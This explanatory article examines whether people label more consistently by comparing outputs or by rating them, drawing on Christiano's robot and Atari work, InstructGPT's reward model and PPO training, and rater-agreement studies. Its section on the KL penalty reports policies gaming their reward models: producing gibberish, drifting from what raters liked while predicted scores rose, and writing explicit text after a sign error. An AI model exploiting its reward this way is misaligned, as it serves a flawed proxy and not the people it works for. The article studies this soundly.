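The two clips in a pair almost never started from the same state, which made the answers harder to interpret. A person might prefer a clip because the robot started in a better position, rather than because of anything it did. Wirth and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no algorithm that could handle such comparisons. For the Atari games, Christiano's team told raters to ignore how the agent got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip. The policies learned well enough to suggest that different starting points were not a serious obstacle.

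The researchers also modified the basic method by training an ensemble, usually of three reward models, each on a random sample of the comparisons. They put the models' predictions on a common scale and used the average as the reward. To choose which pairs to show people, the program drew ten times as many as it needed and kept those on which the models disagreed most. Disagreement was only a rough guide to which answers would be useful, and on some tasks this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

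Christiano and colleagues also changed the model to allow for careless answers. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, a large reward gap gives a wrong answer almost no probability, so one careless answer can produce a huge loss. They assumed instead that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 times the Bradley–Terry probability plus 0.05, so it can never exceed 95%. For a gap of 2, it falls from 88% to 84%. For a gap of 10, a wrong answer produces a loss of about 3 instead of 10.

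### How well it worked

The first tests used tasks that already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. Raters took 3 to 5 seconds per question, so each task took 30 minutes to 5 hours of their time.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, though less steadily. The researchers also tried synthetic comparisons from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also favoured behaviour that usually leads to success. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot, where human comparisons were more useful, apparently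 because the researchers had told raters to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

The method worked less well on seven Atari games, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each. The agents still improved substantially on most games, and on some they matched or beat agents trained on the game's score. Training on human comparisons often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic ones. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they trained beat one trained on the score with a comparable algorithm.

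These results are less certain than the number of tasks suggests. The synthetic results are averages of three or five runs, but each human result is from a single run, and one of the researchers did the judging for two of the robot tasks. The raters needed no numerical scale, but they did share rules for which clip was better. For a one-legged hopping robot, they were to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and to use its height to break a tie.

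The method was meant for goals that have no reward function, such as the backflip, which the researchers taught with 900 comparisons. They used 800 to teach another robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The agent did this much of the time, though changes in the background confused it. The researchers made all these comparisons themselves.

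### Comparisons against exact scores

None of these results shows that comparisons are better than ratings, since good ratings might have worked as well. Christiano and colleagues tested ratings in an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method to see how much it matters. In their "target" version, a program supplied the true total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict these totals by minimising squared error. They compared this with their usual method, using 700 synthetic labels on the robot tasks and about 5,500 on Atari.

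On robot control, comparisons worked much better than exact totals. This is surprising at first, because the totals contain all the information in the comparisons and more. Anyone who knows that two clips earned 12 and 15 also knows which is better.

The researchers attribute this to the size of the rewards, which varied a great deal and made regression harder. Suppose that three clips have totals of 1, 2 and 100. A model that predicts 90 for the third adds 100 to the sum of squared errors, while a model that swaps the first two adds only 2. Training will therefore concentrate on the third clip, although early in training the difference between 1 and 2 may matter most for improving the policy. With comparisons, getting the order of the first two clips wrong can add as much to the loss as getting the order of the last two wrong.

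The Atari results fit this explanation. The researchers limited the Atari rewards to between −1 and 1, so the model effectively had to predict only whether a reward was positive or negative. Comparisons and exact scores still led to quite different results on particular games, but neither was consistently better. The researchers could not limit the rewards this way for the robots, because the size of a reward matters for learning in those tasks.

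This weakens the robot result as evidence about people. A person who rates clips from 1 to 7 can't give a 100, so human ratings already avoid the widest differences in size. But they also contain offsets and random errors that the program's totals did not. The ablation shows that a network can learn more easily from error-free comparisons than from error-free numbers on very uneven scales, but it doesn't test the case where people provide both kinds of label.

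Yet the researchers chose comparisons mainly because they had found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for robot control and for new behaviours such as the backflip. They gave no figures for this, and synthetic labels could not supply any, because a program with access to the true reward is perfectly consistent in either format. In the paper, the claim rests on their own experience of collecting judgements.

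## How InstructGPT learned from rankings

In two projects before InstructGPT, OpenAI trained language models with comparisons, which had previously been used to train robots. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed people a text with four possible continuations or summaries and asked them to pick the best, so that one reading of the text was enough to judge four outputs. With 5,000 such choices, they trained a model to write more cheerful continuations, which people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which raters liked, perhaps because copying is quick to check. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained and supervised their raters much more closely, and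 collected about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the resulting model's summaries to those written by the posters 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to almost everything people ask of a language model. They started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in text mostly from the internet. A model like this often continues a request instead of carrying it out. When asked in French to write a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT, the model they trained from it, wrote the story.

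OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three stages. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written, trained a reward model on people's rankings of several outputs, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the fine-tuned model's reward.

### Contractors and demonstrations

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time and whose written answers averaged 6 out of 7, though they didn't apply these cutoffs strictly. During the project, the researchers answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room.

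Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier version of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so contractors had to write the first prompts. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement. The rest included questions, brainstorming, rewriting and summaries. About 96% of the data was in English.

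Contractors wrote demonstrations, which are examples of the answers the model should give, for about 13,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these to get a supervised model, which supplied most of the outputs for the next stage. After one pass through the demonstrations, this model began to overfit, getting worse at predicting new ones. But people preferred its outputs after more passes, and the reward model scored them higher, so the researchers trained for 16 passes and used the reward model's scores to choose the final version.

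### A rating and a rank for every output

The contractors next judged the models' outputs. For each prompt, a contractor saw four to nine outputs and first assessed them one at a time. The contractor rated each output's overall quality from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. The contractor then ranked all the outputs from best to worst. The instructions encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality.

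The people who trained InstructGPT both rated and ranked the same outputs. The reward model learned from the rankings. The paper treats the ratings as metadata and uses them to evaluate finished models.

An invented example shows what each record contains. The prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." Answer A is clear and correct, B is also correct but a little long, C uses words that a child wouldn't know, and D wrongly claims that the sky reflects the sea. A contractor might record the following:

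| Answer | Rating (1–7) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 4 |

The ranking contains six comparisons: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. The ratings contain only five of these, because A and B have the same rating. But they show that C is closer to B than to D, and that three of the four answers are fairly good.

The ratings and rankings are not independent, because the contractor ranks the outputs just after rating them. Someone who has given C a 5 and D a 3 is unlikely to then rank D above C. The rankings may also be more consistent because the contractor has already looked carefully at each output, which an interface with only comparisons would not require.

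### Why OpenAI had given up on ratings

Ouyang and colleagues took their method from the two earlier projects, and the first of these had tried ratings. Ziegler and colleagues initially asked raters to score each output from 1 to 10. They accepted that a score can carry more information than a choice, but ran into several problems:

- Two good raters often put outputs in roughly the same order but used different numbers, so the researchers had to normalise the scores.
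- Scores sometimes bunched at a few values, such as 7 and 8. A careless rater could then pass the quality checks by giving everything one of those scores.
- As the policy changed during training, raters adjusted to its new outputs and their scores drifted.

Knox and Stone had suspected the same drift in people who train game-playing agents. Ziegler and colleagues also found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently with numbers, and that on artificial tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. They published no figures for any of this, so it is hard to know how serious the problems were.

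Their circumstances also made ratings look worse than they might elsewhere. Freelancers had to judge outputs quickly while the policy was training, and poor work often went unnoticed until the reward model had already learned from it. These conditions affected comparisons too. When choosing the best of four summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, but a researcher and a freelancer agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. InstructGPT's contractors were a small, selected team in regular contact with the researchers, and might have handled a 7-point scale better.

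Stiennon and colleagues had raters mark each comparison on a 9-point scale to show how confident they were that one summary was better. The reward model learned only which summary won. Comparisons that raters were unsure of improved the model less than confident ones, but including them still helped.

### From rankings to a reward model

The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so a prompt with four outputs provided 6 comparisons and a prompt with nine provided 36. A contractor had to read the prompt only once to produce all of these comparisons.

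A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 comparisons, but the eight between neighbours determine the other 28. The researchers first shuffled all the comparisons together, as if each were separate evidence, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. This happened because each output appears in eight comparisons, so the network adjusted to the same text up to eight times.

OpenAI kept all the comparisons from one prompt together as a single item in a training batch. The network computes a reward for each output once, and all the pairs contribute to a single update. This stopped the reward model from overfitting and made it much better at predicting new comparisons. It also saved computation, because nine outputs needed nine passes through the network instead of 36.

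The loss for one prompt is the average over its comparisons:

L(θ) = −[2 / K(K − 1)] · Σ ln σ(R_θ(x, y_w) − R_θ(x, y_l))

The sum runs over all pairs in which the contractor ranked y_w above y_l, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the Bradley–Terry curve. Because of the fraction in front, a prompt with nine outputs doesn't count six times as much as one with four. The researchers dropped pairs the contractor had tied.

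In the blue-sky example, suppose that the reward model currently gives A a reward of 1.0, B 1.2, C 0.5 and D −1.0. It has A and B the wrong way round:

| Comparison | Reward gap | Predicted chance of this result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | −0.2 | 45% | 0.80 |
| A beats C | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| A beats D | 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 |
| B beats C | 0.7 | 67% | 0.40 |
| B beats D | 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 |
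| C beats D | 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 |

The average loss is 0.35. The next adjustment pushes A's reward up and the other three down. B's reward falls only a little, because the comparisons with C and D push it up almost as much as the comparison with A, which the model got wrong, pushes it down. Regression on the ratings would instead push the reward model toward giving A and B the same reward, with C one point lower and D three points lower.

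The reward model was a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. The researchers replaced its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They also tried reward models with 175 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-3. These might predict comparisons better, but their training was less stable and the next stage needed much more computation with them. The researchers used the same 6-billion-parameter model to train policies of three sizes.

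Before the final stage, the researchers shifted all the rewards by the same amount so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average reward of zero. If the demonstrations had averaged 2.3, for example, every reward would have dropped by 2.3, leaving the gaps between rewards unchanged.

### Reinforcement learning with PPO

In the last stage nobody judged the outputs. The policy started as a copy of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the demonstrations, and the reward model took over from the contractors. The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which repeats these steps:

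1. The policy writes an answer to each of 512 prompts, taken from a set of about 31,000 that customers had sent.
2. The reward model gives each finished answer a single reward.
3. A second network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect. The program compares this estimate with the reward that the answer actually received.
4. If an answer did better than expected, training makes its words more probable. If it did worse, training makes them less probable.

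PPO limits how far the policy moves in step 4. Once a word's probability has risen or fallen by about 20% since the policy wrote the answer, pushing it further in the same direction brings no further benefit. The policy then writes new answers and the process starts again. Small steps matter because the rewards are for answers the policy wrote before the update, and they become a poor guide if it changes a lot at once. InstructGPT's training covered 256,000 answers, roughly eight per prompt.

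### The KL penalty

The policy was not free to chase reward at any cost. For each answer, the program subtracted a penalty that depended on how much more probable the answer had become than it was under the supervised model:

total reward = R_θ(x, y) − β · ln[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π is the policy, π_SFT is the supervised model, and β (0.02) sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

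For instance, suppose the policy has made each word of a 100-word answer 1.5 times as probable as before. The logarithm is 100 × ln 1.5, or about 40.5, and the penalty is 0.81. The change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores this answer at least 0.81 higher than the ones it replaces.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for outputs like those it learned from. Stiennon and colleagues showed this by training a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties. At first the summaries improved. With further optimisation, the predicted quality kept rising but raters liked the summaries less, and eventually people tended to reject the summaries that the reward model scored highest. The penalty also discourages the policy from giving nearly the same answer every time.

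When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty from a policy that was learning to write positive text, it produced gibberish such as "easily easily easily!" In another of their experiments, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, but the policy still had to stay close to ordinary language. The raters had been instructed to judge sexually explicit text very harshly, so the policy learned to write fluent, sexually explicit continuations of even innocent openings.

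To choose β for InstructGPT, the team asked people to rate the outputs of policies trained with different values. Ratings were highest when β was between 0.01 and 0.02, and low when it was 0 or 2. The team didn't use the ratings to train the reward model.

Even with the penalty, reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Raising β a hundredfold did not fix this. Ouyang and colleagues had more success when they mixed in some of GPT-3's original training, so that the policy also continued to practise predicting ordinary text. The full objective, which training makes as large as possible, is

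E[R_θ(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ · E[ln π(x)]

The first average is over the policy's answers to customers' prompts, and the second is over passages from GPT-3's original training text. The weight γ was 27.8. In the paper, the name InstructGPT refers only to policies trained with both terms.

### How well it worked

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3%. Two people choosing at random would agree on half. Both figures are similar to the 73% agreement among the summarisation project's own researchers. Ouyang and colleagues did not publish a matching figure for the 1–7 ratings, so we can't tell from their results which format the contractors used more consistently.

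The researchers tested whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of new comparisons by contractors whose judgements they were trained on, and 69.6% of comparisons by contractors in the group left out. The small drop suggests that most of what the models had learned was common to the whole team.

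A model with 72.4% accuracy predicts a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would, but a model may be able to do better. If 84% of contractors favoured the same output in every pair, two of them would agree 73% of the time, while a model that always picked the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found some improvement of this kind when they took the most common answer from three raters instead of a single answer, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one judgement per comparison, because this let them cover more summaries for the same money.

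People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. The second group of raters favoured InstructGPT about as strongly as the contractors who had trained it. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only the information provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

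Some of this improvement came from the demonstrations. But InstructGPT also beat the largest supervised model in 73% of comparisons, so the rankings and reinforcement learning added a good deal. Training the largest InstructGPT policy took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

Average ratings on the 1–7 scale led to largely the same conclusions about which models were better, so the contractors' ratings were informative enough at least for comparing whole systems. A reward model's task is harder because it has to distinguish between two answers to the same prompt, where errors in individual ratings don't average out as easily.

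InstructGPT also picked up faults from the contractors who ranked its answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspect this happened because they told contractors to reward humility, which led the reward model to give hedged answers higher scores. Contractors who scored answers directly under the same instructions would probably have rated hedged answers highly too.

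### The models that customers used

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for customers who used its language models in their own software. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), these models learned from the same human feedback as the models in the InstructGPT paper, using a "similar but slightly different training method".

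OpenAI later disclosed that it had used a method called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", to train text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, two of its main models at the time, and some smaller ones. OpenAI collected outputs from its various models, kept those that raters had given 7 out of 7 for overall quality, and fine-tuned on them together with human demonstrations. These models therefore learned from ratings, although many people assumed they had learned as the InstructGPT paper describes.

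Later in 2022, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which did follow the paper's approach. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI trained it with PPO against a reward model that had learned from comparisons. Scale supplied some of OpenAI's contractors, so it had an interest in presenting the new model as an advance. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quotes a more restrained assessment from Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI. He described text-davinci-003 as largely equivalent to the paper's InstructGPT, and thought it did better with human judges "without being fundamentally more capable" than the underlying model.

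| Model | Human judgements | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 and 002 | Demonstrations and outputs rated 7 out of 7 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| InstructGPT in the paper | Demonstrations and rankings | PPO with a reward model |
| text-davinci-003 | Demonstrations and comparisons | PPO with a reward model |

### Why this doesn't settle the question

Neither the InstructGPT paper nor the sequence of OpenAI's products supports the conclusion that OpenAI tried ratings, then comparisons, and found that comparisons were better.

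The paper compares InstructGPT with GPT-3, the supervised model, and versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on two public collections of language tasks. The results show that demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning together produce a much better assistant than GPT-3. Because none of these models was trained on the 1–7 ratings, the results don't show how much would be lost if ratings replaced the rankings.

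The researchers already had most of what they needed to test whether rankings worked better than ratings. They could have trained a second reward model by regression on the ratings of the same outputs, run PPO with the same settings, and asked people to compare the two policies. The test would have been imperfect, because the contractors knew they would have to rank the outputs after rating them and had the other answers to the same prompt fresh in their minds. Their ratings may therefore have been more consistent than ratings of unrelated outputs would be.

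text-davinci-002 was trained with FeedME and text-davinci-003 with PPO, but the models differ in several ways. FeedME imitates a fixed collection of outputs rated 7. With PPO, the policy writes new answers and learns from the rewards they get, and the reward model that scores them has learned from worse outputs too. The data may also have changed, since OpenAI generally used the best datasets it had when it trained each model. If text-davinci-003 was better, any of these differences could be the reason.

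We would need two more models to separate the effect of the labels from that of the training method. One would use PPO with a reward model trained on ratings, and the other supervised fine-tuning on the outputs that contractors ranked first. Other researchers have since run matched experiments closer to this design.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an attempt to rebuild from scratch the OpenAI summarisation system of Stiennon and colleagues. It lists more than 20 implementation details that matter in practice. The resulting models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence that learning from comparisons works outside OpenAI, but it too leaves open whether ratings would have worked as well.

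Ouyang and colleagues wrote that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient way of providing an alignment signal" and suggested that contractors could instead edit the model's answers or write criticisms of them.

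## Are people more consistent when they compare, and by enough?

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they had found people more consistent with them, and Ziegler and colleagues gave up a 10-point scale for much the same reason, but neither team published figures. The belief is still common, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing applications built on language models, repeats that comparisons often produce higher agreement because they simplify the rater's task. Researchers who have measured both formats have found a smaller and less regular difference. Even a real difference may not be enough, because a single comparison doesn't show how far apart two outputs are. Comparisons therefore need to contain less noise than ratings to be equally useful.

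### Measuring agreement

Agreement between raters measures whether different people give the same answer about the same output, and self-agreement measures whether one person gives the same answer again later. Two raters with settled but different tastes will each agree with themselves but not with each other, while someone who often guesses will agree with neither themselves nor others. Developers can average out guessing by collecting more judgements and correct for leniency by standardising each person's ratings, but neither step removes a real difference in taste.

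The simplest measure is the percentage of answers that match, but it makes no allowance for luck. Two people who choose between two outputs at random will match half the time, whereas two people who pick grades from 1 to 7 at random will match only one time in seven. Many researchers therefore use Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between raters who judged the same item. D_e is the average disagreement between answers drawn at random from the whole collection. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree, 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance, and negative if they agree less than that. When raters choose between two outputs, each mismatch counts as 1. For ratings, researchers often use the squared difference, so a 2 and a 5 from different raters count as nine times the disagreement of a 2 and a 3.

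Suppose two raters match on 80% of their comparisons. If each picks the left-hand output half the time, they would mismatch 50% of the time by chance, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. If each picks the left-hand output 90% of the time, they would mismatch only 18% of the time by chance, and alpha falls to −0.11. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) gives a similar example, in which two sets of labels with the same percentage agreement have alphas of 0.24 and −0.06. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would give an alpha of about 0.45 if both sides won equally often.

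Alpha for ratings also falls when people use the scale differently. If one rater gives three summaries 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, they agree completely about the order and the gaps, but alpha is only 0.55. Standardising each rater's scores separately raises it to 1.

People also agree more easily about outputs that clearly differ. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that human raters agreed more with one another when AI ratings also distinguished between the two responses, in both text and audio. Agreement varies too with the question raters are asked. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024), human ratings of one collection of summaries have an alpha of 0.41 for relevance and 0.80 for consistency with the source. A fair test of comparisons against direct scores therefore has to use the same outputs and the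 same question.

### The same translations in both formats

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) reports a test of this kind on machine translation. In the earlier eBay project, 148,000 star ratings from shoppers had failed to improve a translation system, and the researchers suspected the ratings were too unreliable.

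The researchers took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations. Sixteen people graded the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen people saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". All were university students fluent in both languages. To measure self-agreement, they showed 200 of the single translations and 100 of the pairs twice.

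| Krippendorff's alpha | Ratings | Standardised ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.231 | 0.282 | 0.239 |
| Self-agreement, average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between the most self-consistent raters | – | 0.506 | 0.391 |
| Between raters, without the most disputed items | – | 0.324 | 0.352 |

Agreement between raters was almost the same in the two formats. Standardising the ratings improved them significantly, which suggests that people did favour different parts of the scale. The standardised ratings did better than comparisons, which had no equivalent correction, but the difference was not significant.

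People agreed with themselves more when they compared, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.16). Self-agreement varied widely from person to person in both groups, so with only 30 people the study could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

People who compared were more consistent with themselves but no more consistent with one another. To explain this, Kreutzer and colleagues point to pairs that are hard to judge, such as two similar translations that both contain errors. People may disagree about whether a missing word is worse than a clumsy phrase, even if each of them always gives the same answer.

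Removing unreliable raters made more difference than changing the format. When the researchers kept only the eight people with the highest self-agreement on ratings, agreement between them rose to 0.506. For comparisons, they kept five people, and agreement reached 0.391. When they instead removed disputed items, keeping at least 70% of the material, agreement was slightly higher for comparisons than for ratings.

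Discarding inconsistent raters can also change the results. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this with two datasets of human feedback in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many people have no settled opinion on such questions and make one up when asked. If so, neither comparisons nor scores can measure those people's preferences on these questions.

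The students found comparing slightly easier than rating, scoring them 5.7 and 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy. Those who rated had trouble weighing different kinds of error, and those who compared had trouble with translations that were similar or similarly bad. Such pairs were probably less common than usual, because the researchers had picked pairs with widely different scores on an automatic measure of quality. A policy in training often produces several answers of about the same quality, which would make comparisons harder than they were here.

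### What the reward models learned

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a regression reward model on the standardised ratings and a Bradley–Terry reward model on the comparisons. Since 800 translations are very few for training a neural network, they mixed in 90,000 others with automatic quality scores. They tested both models on 1,314 new translations by checking how well the rewards predicted the number of edits needed to turn each one into a reference translation.

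The model trained on ratings had a rank correlation of 0.22 with this measure, and the model trained on comparisons had one of 0.13. Keeping only the most consistent raters raised the ratings model's correlation to 0.23 and left the comparison model's almost unchanged.

More reliable raters can't fully explain why ratings did better. When the researchers replaced the human judgements with ones computed from the reference translations, which removed human inconsistency, ratings still led by 0.26 to 0.13. Christiano found the reverse for simulated robots: comparisons worked better than exact scores. But the robots' scores differed enormously in size, while these ratings all lay between 0 and 1. The comparison model also had only 400 pairs to learn from, and the researchers suspect it overfitted.

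Finally, they used each reward model to train the translation system with reinforcement learning:

| Training signal | BLEU score |
|---|---|
| None (original system) | 27.0 |
| Human ratings used directly, without a reward model | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on human comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on human ratings | 28.1 |
| Unlimited rewards computed from reference translations | 32.5 |

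Ratings brought a gain of 1.1 BLEU points and comparisons 0.8. The difference is small, and BLEU is only a rough proxy for what readers prefer. The larger contrast is with the eBay project, where 148,000 casual ratings had brought no improvement. Here, a few hundred translations judged carefully by people who knew both languages were enough to produce a gain.

### Can't we turn ratings into comparisons?

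Developers can always turn one person's ratings into comparisons. According to the data processing inequality, processing data can't add information to it, so comparisons derived from ratings can't contain more information than the ratings themselves. This might seem to imply that collecting ratings can't be worse than collecting comparisons.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this argument with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 workers and randomly assigned each to one of two versions. In one version, workers gave a number for every item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. In the other, they saw two items and picked the one with the larger number. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) published revised figures in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*.

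The researchers turned each worker's numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. They then counted how many of these derived comparisons were wrong, with a tie as half an error, and did the same for the direct comparisons:

| Task | Errors, direct comparisons | Errors, derived from numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% |
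| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 44% | 42% |

In six of seven tasks, direct comparisons had fewer errors than comparisons derived from the numbers people gave each item. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, which applies only to data we already have, because asking a different question produces different data. Differences in leniency between workers can't explain the extra errors in derived comparisons, because both numbers came from the same worker. Ties may explain some of those errors.

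The tasks most like judging a summary give the weakest support for comparisons. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so their "errors" are the share of answers on which workers disagreed. Comparisons did slightly better on one and slightly worse on the other. The figures also differ between the two versions of the paper. In the 2014 version, comparisons had the lower error on taglines (29% versus 31%), and the error for distances derived from numbers was 46% rather than 20%.

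Workers finished the comparison version of every task faster. For the search results, they took 105 seconds instead of 185. But these times are for the whole task, and one comparison covers two items, so they don't show that a single comparison takes less time than a single rating.

### How much less noise is enough?

Fewer errors per answer don't settle the matter, because a number can convey more than a choice between two options. To weigh one against the other, Shah and colleagues assume that each of d outputs has a true quality w, which lies within a distance B of the average. A rating is the true quality plus a random error:

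rating of A = w_A + e, where e has variance σ_c²

A comparison follows Thurstone's simplest model. The rater picks A if

w_A − w_B + e > 0, where e has variance σ²

Suppose we collect n judgements and spread them evenly over the d outputs, or over all possible pairs. With ratings, each output gets n/d judgements, so the expected squared error in its estimated quality is dσ_c²/n. The researchers proved that the best achievable worst-case error with comparisons is also proportional to dσ²/n, multiplied by a factor that depends only on B and σ. In both formats, then, doubling the number of judgements halves the squared error, and doubling the number of outputs doubles it. A larger dataset therefore favours neither format, and the choice depends on how noisy the answers are and how widely the outputs differ.

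The researchers could not calculate the factor exactly, but they proved that it lies between two limits, b_ℓ and b_u. Comparisons are better if b_u·σ² < σ_c², and ratings are better if b_ℓ·σ² > σ_c². The limits are far apart. With the constants in the 2014 version and B equal to σ, b_ℓ is about 0.00002 and b_u is about 10,000, so comparisons are certain to be better only if the typical error of a rating is more than 100 times that of a comparison. Shah and colleagues recommend first collecting a few judgements in each format to measure the noise.

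An easier case gives a more useful threshold. Suppose there are many outputs of nearly equal quality. A comparison then provides 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in a numerical estimate of the difference with the same noise. Comparisons lead to the smaller error if

σ² < (4/π) · σ_c² ≈ 1.27 σ_c²

If people compared two outputs by rating each and subtracting, they would make two independent errors, so σ² would be 2σ_c² and ratings would work better. For comparisons to work better, comparing has to remove at least 36% of this variance. It can if people make smaller errors when they see both outputs together, or if much of the noise in the ratings is leniency, which cancels in a comparison.

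For example, suppose that leniency and random error each contribute a variance of 1 to a rating, so σ_c² is 2. A comparison contains two random errors but no leniency, so σ² is also 2. With an average of 100 judgements per output, the expected squared errors are as follows:

| Format | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Ratings, each from a different person | 0.020 |
| Comparisons | 0.016 |
| Ratings with leniency perfectly removed | 0.010 |

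Comparisons do better than the raw ratings here but worse than the corrected ones. They would do worse than the raw ratings too if each comparison took over about 27% longer than a rating, because the same money would buy fewer of them. In the robot study by White and colleagues, a comparison took about 60% longer than a rating on a two-grade scale.

Comparisons also become less informative when outputs are far apart in quality. If the gap is 2σ, the better output wins 98% of the time, and each comparison provides only about a fifth as much information about the size of the gap as it would if the outputs were equally good. Errors also accumulate if raters compare each output only with its neighbours in a long chain. The total squared error then grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of outputs, instead of the square.

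Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five workers at a time to estimate the true values in three tasks. Comparisons gave a clearly smaller squared error than numerical answers for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat smaller one for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had been about equally noisy, the errors were nearly equal (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. The result for distances is less certain because it is identical in both versions of the paper, even though the raw error rate for numerical answers fell from 46% to 20% between them.

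### When raters use different scales

The best result in the example above depended on removing leniency perfectly, but real differences between raters can be large and irregular. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 art experts to grade Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. All the experts first looked at reference paintings for each grade and could consult them throughout. Their average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one expert gave the extreme grades 1 and 5 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. These gaps partly reflect the paintings, since each group of five experts judged a different category.

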